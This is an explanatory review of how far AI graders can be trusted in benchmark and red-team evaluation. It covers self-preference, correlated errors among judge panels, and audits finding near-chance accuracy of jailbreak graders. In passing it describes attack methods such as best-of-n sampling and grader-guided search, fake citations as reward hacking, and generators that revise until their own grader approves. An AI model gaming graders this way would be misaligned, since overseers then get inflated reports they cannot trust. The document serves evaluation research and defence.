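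The three outside models accepted multiple-choice questions at rates close to the original grader's 98%. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the original grader accepted 96%, GPT-5.1 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67%. Adjusted to the normal mix of passes and failures, the outside models' agreement with the original grader was a kappa of about 0.13, barely above chance. They also agreed poorly with one another, so their verdicts don't show which grader was right. Chen and colleagues conclude that 97.8% measures how many questions one particular grader accepts. The real test would be data from students, which they don't have.

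The last route needs no loop. A builder who can't recognise an error in virology will not think to test the grader on one. They will try an empty answer, some gibberish and an obvious refusal, and the grader will reject all three. This is evidence that f is low for gibberish, but f remains unknown for fluent wrong answers, which are the ones that matter. Koren (2026) notes in *Theorist Toolbox* that a model checking its own proofs cannot flag an error it does not perceive. The same is true of the person supervising the model. Known-bad controls, which are cases planted because they are wrong, close this gap only if somebody can write a convincing wrong case.

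### Is checking easier than writing?

A fair objection is that checking work is often easier than producing it. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying the factors to check the answer is easy. A model could be a mediocre writer of test items and still judge them well.

The advantage is largest when a mechanical procedure can check the output conclusively. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a persuasive style makes no difference. A program can substitute a proposed solution into an equation, or confirm that a question has four options and one marked answer.

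Even a mechanical check can miss more errors from one generator than from another. Iyengar counted the wrong programs that passed the original tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but failed a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right, so a thin set of tests catches fewer of them. A false-positive rate measured on one generator may therefore be far too low for its successor, even when the tests stay the same.

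Checking also gets harder when the grader must notice something missing. A multiple-choice question shows all its options, but the answer key for a fill-in-the-blank question should list every acceptable word, so the grader has to think of any that were left out. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 fill-in questions that the original grader had passed, and it judged the key incomplete in 12 of them.

Plausible technical prose is hard to check. A laboratory protocol with the wrong temperature reads just like one with the right temperature. To tell them apart, a checker has to know the correct value, look it up or run the experiment, which takes most of the knowledge needed to write the protocol. So the objection that checking is easier than writing holds for the form of a safety benchmark item but mostly fails for its technical content.

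*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that generates questions about time-series data, similarly limits its model-based verifier to shallow checks such as relevance and ambiguity. The verifier doesn't judge whether answers are correct, so its approval means less but is easier to believe.

### Stronger graders and larger panels

Another reply is to use a better grader. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) reject this on principle in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They argue that when one model validates another's claim, the system gains no new observation of the world, so the claim is no better justified than before. A more capable validator doesn't help, because it also produces only claims.

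Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is too strong if it means that a model's verdict can never be evidence. Koren had one model propose results in economic theory while a model from another company tried to refute them, and the pair caught three of their own false claims. That was a single worked example, but it shows that a second model can sometimes tell good from bad. If experts have measured how often a grader approves good outputs (t) and bad ones (f) on labelled cases, its approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by t/f. This holds even if the grader observed nothing, because the people who labelled the cases had already made the observations. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument still shows that a model's capability can't replace measuring t and f.

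The measurement also has to use outputs like those the grader will face. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, statistically tested whether a model could replace a human grader. When compared with one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. One expert's marks are weak evidence for a general claim, but a team that had validated the grader only on human-written solutions would have missed this failure.

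*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) has the same gap. Its grader judges attempts to combine conflicting edits to a program. It made no false approvals on 292 cases with human labels, and the published rates imply that about 111 of those cases were bad, so this is good evidence of a low f. But the cases came from conventional software tools, and the study then used the grader on solutions written by language models. In a separate sample of 20 cases, a related grader had a precision of 88%, but approving everything would have given 80% because 16 of the cases were good. The grader approved two of the four bad cases.

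Adding graders helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two selective graders, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, err independently and both approve an item, their ratios multiply to 81. If they always make the same mistakes, the second approval leaves the ratio at 9.

Iyengar tested this on public data from eight model judges, comparing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the majority approved more of the correct answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), so the likelihood ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, and voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share. The extra verdicts did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where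 the majority approved a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones.

A team that claims its panel is more reliable than one grader therefore has to show, on labelled cases, that the panel has a higher t/f. Agreement within the panel doesn't show this. In the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), models wrote the questions and reference answers, and judges from three companies scored other models' responses against those references. The judges' scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.80, and every judge ranked the tested models in the same order. The paper takes this as a sign that averaging the judges worked. But if a reference answer is wrong, three careful judges will all mark a correct response down.

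### What the verdict rests on

If another model's opinion isn't enough, a grader has to be checked against something else. In *Grading the Graders* (August 2026), Yin sorts verification schemes into levels by the source of truth they rely on. The examples in the last column apply these levels to benchmark items.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
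| L0 | A model's say-so | Nothing | A model rates a question as accurate |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the task | The text obeys the rule | Every question has one marked answer |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as known answers or measurements | The proposed answer is correct | An official standard confirms the stored answer |
| L3 | A system that can fully decide one property | Nothing is missing, for that property | A solver finds every root of an equation |
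| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, across the domain | A proof assistant checks a formal proof |
| L5 | A universal verifier | Everything | Impossible |

Yin places a second model's answer at L0. It is external to the generator but not independent of it, since similar models tend to make similar errors. A source counts as L2 only if its errors are unrelated to the generator's. A measured boiling point and the result of running a program both qualify.

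Claims about the open world, including medical and legal claims and most of the technical content of a safety benchmark, can't be checked beyond L2, because no formal system contains all the relevant facts. An L2 check can confirm that each listed answer is right, but it can't detect missing answers. In one of Yin's examples, the full solution to a problem was 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2 and still passed the check by substitution.

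Even at the higher levels, a proof assistant confirms only that a proof establishes the stated theorem. A model may have written that statement, and it may not be the theorem anyone wanted. Yin's own mathematics system had a similar problem. A language model working alone solved all 20 test problems in each of three runs. When the system split the problems into parts and verified each part, it solved 16, 15 and 13, largely because the model sometimes split a problem wrongly and the verifier then checked the wrong parts.

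*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows how much an L2 anchor can add. Its grader marked answers to legal questions using the official answers, and two of the researchers marked the same answers by hand. The grader approved 85% of the correct answers and 3% of the incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 26. It approved only 62% of all the answers, but nearly 99% of those it approved were correct. The official answers also let people without legal training do the marking, which would be hard in a field without published answers.

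An anchor such as a correct analysis doesn't help if the grader uses it poorly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o had the correct analysis when it marked essays for a Polish legal examination. It gave every essay a higher mark than the human examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses they had listed. It gave one of the better essays 90 points and a much worse one 85.

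Yin says the levels describe where a verdict comes from, not how accurate it is. In one of the paper's tests, for example, an L0 filter blocked every attack aimed at it. The classification has only weak support so far. Model raters applying the scheme agreed with each other at a kappa of roughly 0.8 but with Yin at only 0.43 to 0.55, and no independent human raters have tried it. By the scheme's own standard, the agreement among models shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't establish that it is correct.

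So an anchored grader still needs testing against people's labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates t and f from such labels, which also makes it possible to correct the raw score. The labelled set must include enough bad cases. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a model that searches the web to decide whether citations in other models' answers were real. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the first 50 citations checked. But answering "real" every time would have scored 88%, and with only six fabricated citations in the sample, the difference could have been chance. Naboulsi then labelled 150 more, chosen to include many fabrications. The grader caught 57 of 73 fabrications, while a grader that approves everything would have caught none.

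## Do models favour, or share the errors of, the outputs they grade?

When a model wrongly approves its own output, the likely causes are self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs higher than independent judges do, and shared ignorance, where generator and grader have learned the same mistake. Suppose a model writes a medical answer with a wrong dose and then approves it. If self-preference is the only cause, a grader from another company should mark the answer down. But if both companies' models learned the wrong dose from the same websites, the second grader will approve it too.

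The usual remedy is to use a grader from a different model family, which roughly means a different developer. This deals with self-preference but may not reduce shared errors, so how much it helps depends on which of the two is larger.

### Eight models grading medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, looked for self-preference in medicine. They gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The answers were anonymous and in random order. The team did the same with 200 simulated consultations, which the models ranked at four different lengths. Including two smaller checks, the study included 13,760 judgements.

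The study measures self-preference in three ways. Answer Rank Bias is the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +2. Answer Score Bias is the score a model gave its own answer minus the average score the others gave it, with scores from 0 to 5. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing answers that a model ranks below its own. The table shows four of the eight models.

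| Grader | Average rank of its answers, all graders | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by at least 0.32. In the consultations, the average was lower, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on length.

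The three measures can give opposite results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did, yet ranked them above almost all the other models' answers, presumably because it scores everything harshly. Qwen 3.5 122B lost most of its comparisons because its answers were weak, but it still ranked them higher than the other graders did. Claude Opus 5's bias of +0.97 was nearly the largest possible, because the other graders already ranked its answers second on average, which left only about one place to gain.

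Written criteria did not remove the bias. When the graders ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions without the five criteria, the bias was +1.26, practically the same as with them. Ansari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted when graders used a rubric of yes-or-no questions. Showing the graders who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names therefore offers little protection, and the graders must be responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

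The doctors' review of these answers is incomplete, so it is unclear whose rankings were right. This matters because a model can also get a positive Answer Rank Bias by failing to recognise its own mistakes. If it writes a wrong dose and later accepts it, while the other seven models mark it down, it will rank that answer higher than they do without any favouritism. If all eight models have learned the wrong dose, Answer Rank Bias can't detect the error, because it only compares each grader with the rest of the panel. It can't detect preferences that the whole panel shares for the same reason. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, a bigger effect than the average self-preference, and Answer Rank Bias can't show whether they deserved the higher rank.

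Graders also favoured answers from their own model family, by an average of 1.27 places, but that average includes each model's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem because its judges never score their own outputs, so any preference for their family can't simply be a preference for the same model.

### When a model's answers really are better

A high win rate is weak evidence of bias because a good model ought to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, correct for this with a gold judgement, an independent estimate of which answer is better. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

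DBG = (model's win rate by its own verdicts) − (model's win rate by the gold judgements)

A score above zero indicates self-preference. Three models in the study, each judging its own outputs against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, show how much the subtraction matters.

| Model | Win rate, own verdicts | Win rate, gold | DBG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
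| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B's result in the first column reflects how much better it was than its opponent, not extreme bias. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers more often than not, but still less often than their quality warranted.

Small models had the worst scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the 14B version. Style explains part of the bias, since the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style. Training two models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both, but this remedy looks dangerous because the models will probably learn the same mistakes.

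The gold judgements were the majority vote of three other models. They matched human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. If the judge and the gold models share a mistake, it cancels out in the subtraction, so a badly wrong grader can still have a DBG score close to zero. Gold judgements from domain experts would fix this, but they are expensive.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality, so it did not need a gold verdict on each pair. Two models that took no other part in the test scored every answer out of 10, and answers within a quarter of a point counted as equal. The study showed graders each pair in both orders and counted how often a grader chose its own answer both times. It then subtracted the rate at which the grader chose a given answer in similar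 pairs written by other models. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers, and 3 were close to zero. The results ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is hard to reconcile with the medical study, where every model favoured itself. The two studies used different models, questions and measures of answer quality. If the two scoring models overrate Claude's answers, for example, the answers they rate as equal to Claude's are actually better, and a fair grader would choose them. Human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time on cases chosen to be difficult, so this kind of error is possible.

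Yang and colleagues had the more biased graders choose the better answer on each of five qualities, instead of scoring the two answers separately, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Requiring direct comparisons may therefore help where a list of criteria alone does not, though most of the bias remained.

### Does it matter who wrote the mistake?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reports the test that comes closest to separating the two causes. The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and measured how likely the same model, as a grader, was to choose its wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference, because the second comparison includes none of the grader's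 own answers.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%, compared with 42.1% for other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 23.3 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, and its self-preference was 0.3 points.

The team reran four earlier studies of self-preference this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of what those studies would have counted as self-preference also appeared when another model had written the wrong answer. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than inferior ones from another source.

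So most of the undue approval in these experiments came from graders that couldn't identify the right answer. Replacing such a grader with one from another model family helps only if the new grader can identify it.

The remaining 10.4% could include some shared ignorance. A model's own wrong answer is presumably the one it finds most plausible, so it might prefer that answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that made the same mistake as the grader. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so the specific mistake doesn't seem to explain all of the 10.4%.

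Most of these models are old. The larger ones often had more self-preference left after the correction, and the medical study found a lot of self-preference in models from 2026. The 10.4% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for today's graders.

Shared ignorance may also grow as generators improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers used in training. In one of them, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers at first, but 83% as the generator got stronger. The thin programming tests showed the same pattern, passing more of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weaker model's.

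### How many votes does a panel have?

A panel of graders from different companies would catch most errors if the graders made unrelated mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do by counting how often the graders were wrong about the same items.

The calculation starts with pairs of graders. Suppose two graders each get 20 of 100 items wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4 items. Suppose they are both wrong on 12. The correlation between their errors, written φ, is then

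φ = (0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Here 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. For a panel of k graders with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With φ = 0.5, three graders are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes and ten are worth about 1.8. Adding more graders can never bring the total above 1/φ, which here is 2 votes. Here, k graders are worth n votes if averaging their correlated errors leaves as much random variation as averaging n independent errors. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people in one household gives a pollster less information than interviewing ten strangers.

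Kohli used nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

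The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Some correlation is expected because some items are hard for every model, but differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the roughly 22-point gap.

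All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or one in eleven. If their errors had been independent, the error rate on unanimous items would have been about one in 5,000.

Using models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. No stable method of weighting the votes recovered more than 11% of the lost accuracy.

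Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes, so the low figure is probably not just due to ambiguous sentence pairs, on which the human majority may be wrong. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. In a separate test, where the models chose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

None of these tasks involved safety. The number for a panel grading virology answers could be higher or lower, and anyone with expert labels can calculate it. Lower seems more likely, since models presumably learn a specialist field from the same small literature, but that is a guess. Gupta and Joshi repeat the finding about two votes in their review but do not measure it again.

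### Bias checks in safety benchmarks

The few checks that use actual safety verdicts give mixed results. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, had three judges score replies from all three judges' model families. One judge scored its own family's replies 0.99 higher. The paper warns against averaging the judges' scores in such a case, because a judge whose scores for dangerous replies are outliers will skew the average.

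The child-safety benchmark CAREBench has 500 prompts, some written as if by vulnerable children and others as if by people who want to exploit them. Its three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were also among the seven models tested. To check for self-preference, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) recalculated every model's failure rate using one grader at a time. They saw no strong sign that graders favoured models from their own families.

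That check could only have caught a very large bias. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7%, so even if a GPT-5.4 grader wrongly passed a third of GPT-5.4's failures, GPT-5.4 would still score far below Claude. Raw win rates have the same problem, because real differences between the models can hide bias in the grader.

A better test in the same paper did find self-preference. It was a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts that adjusted for how strict each grader was and how often each tested model failed overall. The odds that a grader called a reply unacceptable were 30% lower when the reply came from a model in the grader's own family. For example, a grader that would normally flag 30% of a model's replies would flag about 23% if the model were in its family. The published p-value implies that the regression could reliably have detected a reduction in the odds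 as small as about 15%. This estimate assumes that the verdicts are independent, which isn't quite true because three graders judged each reply.

The bias doesn't account for Claude's good result. Opus 4.6 supplies 70% of the weight in the benchmark's combined score, but its own failure rate stayed relatively low when the researchers removed it from the grading panel. Neither test would reveal an error that all three graders share, such as overlooking the same warning sign in a message to a child.

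*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental-health counsellors, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and reports strong agreement between the grader's verdicts and human annotations. An overall agreement figure can't rule out self-preference, because a grader could agree with human annotators on most replies and still be lenient towards models from its own family.

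A check for self-preference would have had little data, because only one of the eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from the same developer as the grader, GPT-4o-mini. A more pressing concern is that GPT-4o-mini also played the client and revised each attack, for up to five rounds, until its own verdict was "harmful". This makes the design circular, as with any generator that revises its work until the grader passes it.

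### A model that flags its own conversations

Self-grading can still be informative. Zhang, Xia and colleagues had a Claude model assess its own conversations. It flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier had labelled potentially harmful and 1% of the rest, so its verdicts clearly carry information about the stronger classifier's labels.

The task probably makes this easier than grading one's own medical answers. Misuse often shows in the user's request, which the model didn't write. The model can recognise a request for help with fraud without finding a mistake in its own knowledge. Self-preference may still account for some of the missing 22%. One could test this by having the model review similar conversations by another model and comparing the two rates, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers.

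The Claude model's true sensitivity could be lower than 78%, because the stronger classifier may also miss harmful conversations. Suppose 100 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier recognises 80 of them. The Claude model flags 78% of those 80, or about 62. If it also misses the 20 that the classifier missed, its true sensitivity is 62%, but those 20 are labelled harmless, so missing them is scored as correct. Only labels from domain experts would reveal them, and they are most likely to be technical conversations, where the harm lies in a detail that neither model recognises.

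## How often do graders match human labels on red-team outputs?

Researchers who have compared graders with people on replies to red-team attacks report agreement from 13% to 93%. Differences between graders explain only part of this range, since in one study a single grader agreed with people on 13% of one model's replies and 91% of another's. The figures also depend on how researchers chose the replies, which models wrote them, and what labellers were told to count as harmful.

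### An audit that found near-chance accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached the most pessimistic conclusion, that graders do only slightly better than chance on attacked models. The team sent 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests to four openly available models, from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It sent the requests both unaltered and disguised by four kinds of attack. One attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request, and another uses a grader's scores to guide its search.

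Most attempts ended in a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and labelling them all would have cost too much. The team ran the StrongREJECT grader first and had people label only the replies it scored as harmful. Labellers used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies. Workers hired through Labelbox, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272.

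StrongREJECT had flagged every reply that people labelled in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but they judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful (22%). StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five. The preprint gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the conference abstract also has 6,642. The preprint also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless replies, giving 78% as harmful.

The team then tested four other graders: HarmBench's trained classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. It used a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right half the time. The graders' overall accuracies were mostly between 51% and 59%. The preprint gives the average as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both close to guessing.

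A badly placed cut-off could cause this, even if a grader scored harmful replies higher than harmless ones. To check, the team measured how often a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, which is too low for any cut-off to produce accurate verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the failures to three differences between these replies and those developers use to validate graders. Attacks can distort the model's text, each target model has its own way of writing, and some topics are harder to judge than others (such as subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence). These differences also interact. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests but 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Accuracy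 on one combination of attack and model is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another.

### When all the graders agree

The team also checked whether agreement among the graders was a sign that they were right. It scored agreement on each reply as

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of graders that call the reply harmful. With four graders, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if one dissents and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests the average score was close to 1, yet most of the verdicts were wrong.

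When three of the four graders were wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too, and its accuracy on those replies was as low as 17%. Safety graders therefore share errors, as Kohli's nine models did on other tasks.

The team collected 971 replies that at most one of the four graders judged correctly and published them as JudgeStressTest, a dataset for testing new graders. These replies make up about 35% of the balanced subset, compared with about 24% expected if four graders with 55% accuracy made their mistakes independently. JudgeStressTest needs to be used alongside an ordinary sample, because a program that reversed the majority verdict of the original four graders would get a perfect score on it.

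The second dataset, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate, with an average accuracy of 70%. Some of this gain is probably luck, since the team chose the requests and measured the improvement with the same labels, and the balanced subset has only about 27 replies per request. Removing requests that are hard to grade also changes what the benchmark covers. If graders struggle with propaganda, a benchmark without propaganda requests will have more accurate scores but won't detect a model that writes propaganda.

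### What the coin-flip figure describes

The audit's sample is hard to grade because of how it was selected. Filtering with StrongREJECT had removed most of the plain refusals, which graders rarely get wrong, and one grader had already misjudged every remaining harmless reply as harmful.

Suppose a red-team test produces 10,000 replies, of which 200 are harmful. A screening grader flags 180 of the harmful replies and 620 harmless ones, and people label those 800. A second grader correctly classifies half of the 180 harmful replies and half of the 620 harmless ones. It marks the other 9,200 replies harmless, and is wrong only about the 20 harmful ones that the screening grader missed.

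| | Replies | Second grader correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled replies | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Other replies | 9,200 | 9,180 | 99.8% |
| All replies | 10,000 | 9,580 | 96% |

The same grader is right about half the time on the labelled sample and 96% of the time overall. The audit's figures are therefore compatible with the high agreement that developers report, as long as the developers' samples include many obvious refusals.

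The 96% isn't reassuring, though. The second grader flags 90 harmful replies and 310 harmless ones, so it reports an attack success rate of 4% when the true rate is 2%, and more than three-quarters of the successes it reports are false. Most of the doubtful positive verdicts in a test fall among the kind of replies that the audit sampled, so the audit's results are a good reason to distrust reported successes. But they can't show how often graders miss harmful replies in a whole test, because nobody labelled the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

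Labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. Most of the labels came from hired workers with no stated expertise in weapons or hacking, which matters less for judging compliance than for judging whether an answer works. But indirect refusal (level 2) and partial compliance (level 3) are hard to tell apart, because both can describe a reply with incomplete information. A grader whose instructions exclude vague or minimal answers will disagree with many level 3 labels even when it follows those instructions correctly.

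Different definitions probably explain some of the errors, but not most of them. If the graders had only used a different threshold, their scores should still have risen with the five-level human ratings. But the scores for Llama 3.1 8B's replies had no consistent relationship with those ratings, even after the team averaged several graders' scores.

Labelling mistakes can't explain the result either. The researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. If 5% of all labels were wrong in each direction, a perfect grader would still match about 90% of the labels in the balanced subset.

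### Counting the first success

As the best-of-392 comparison showed, a grader's occasional mistakes add up when one positive verdict in many attempts counts as a success. With a false-positive rate of f and n independent harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 2% false-positive rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
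|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

The last column has the maximum number of attempts in the audit's most persistent attack. With that many attempts, even a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would report a false success on most requests. A validation set of a few hundred replies is too small to detect an error rate that low.

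The calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. If the 2% false-positive rate instead comes from a grader that always misjudges refusals to 2% of the requests and never misjudges the rest, 100 attempts at a request are no more likely to produce a false success than one. Real graders presumably fall between these extremes. An attack that uses the grader's scores to guide its search could produce more false successes than the calculation predicts, because the search may lead it towards replies that the grader misjudges.

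In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. Screening may explain part of this, since it had already removed refusals that would have lowered the ratings in the early rounds. The effect of repeated attempts is clearer for the smallest Gemma model, where the attack with up to 10,000 attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once the team corrected for the grader's false positives.

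The study recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request rather than just the first. If each flagged reply independently had a 22% chance of being truly harmful, the overall rate in the labelled sample, ten of them would include at least one truly harmful reply 92% of the time. But this calculation doesn't apply to a model that always refuses, because all its flagged replies are false positives, and with enough attempts it will produce ten of them.

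Fixing the number of attempts and raising the threshold avoids that problem. With a 2% false-positive rate and 100 attempts, requiring five positive verdicts reduces the chance of a false success from 87% to 5%. However, the test will then often miss a model that actually complies once or twice in 100 attempts, which could be enough for a patient attacker. Having a person read the flagged replies would catch such a model without counting the false positives.

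### Same replies, different grader

Grading the same replies with a second grader shows how much a score depends on the grader. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) did this with Garak, a free program that runs many types of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. The study ran 25 types of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own graders, most of which apply fixed rules such as searching for certain phrases, judged the replies first. Grok 4.1 then judged them using general written instructions.

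The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 attack types, and on more than half for six. The disagreement was 97% for one type and about 1% for another.

Disagreement doesn't show which grader is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. On the 22 unstable attack types, Grok matched the reference 89% of the time and Garak's graders matched it 72% of the time, though Garak's fixed rules did better than Grok on four of the types. On the type with 97% disagreement, Garak's rule matched the reference only 2% of the time, which suggests that it gives nearly every reply the same wrong verdict or has the verdicts backwards. A majority vote of three model graders matched the reference 88% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone.

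To check GPT-5.2 as the reference grader, the first author labelled 200 replies. GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.85. Its 14 errors were 10 false positives and 4 missed successes. Several of the false positives came from attacks that hide a message in code, where GPT-5.2 counted a partial decoding as a success. With 200 labels, the true agreement could plausibly be from about 89% to 96%. The check is limited because it relied on one annotator who had helped design the study, but the result is still much better than any in the coin-flip audit.

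*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, reports an even larger gap between two model graders. On one of the older multi-turn benchmarks it uses for comparison, Llama Guard judged 0.6% of attacks on GPT-5 successful, while GPT-4o-mini judged 51.9% successful.

They also compared Llama Guard and a GPT grader with human labels on replies from five models. They don't state the sample size, but their agreement, kappa and false-positive figures are all consistent with 149 replies per model. Assuming that number, we can calculate how many replies people judged harmful and what share of those each grader caught, as shown below.

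| Target model | Harmful, by human label | Llama Guard: agreement | Llama Guard: sensitivity | Llama Guard: false positives | GPT grader: agreement | GPT grader: sensitivity | GPT grader: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 134 | 77% | 81% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 140 | 79% | 81% | 56% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 78% | 76% | 18% | 89% | 89% | 13% |
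| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 79% | 78% | 0% | 91% | 92% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 93% | 91% | 2% | 46% | 26% | 2% |

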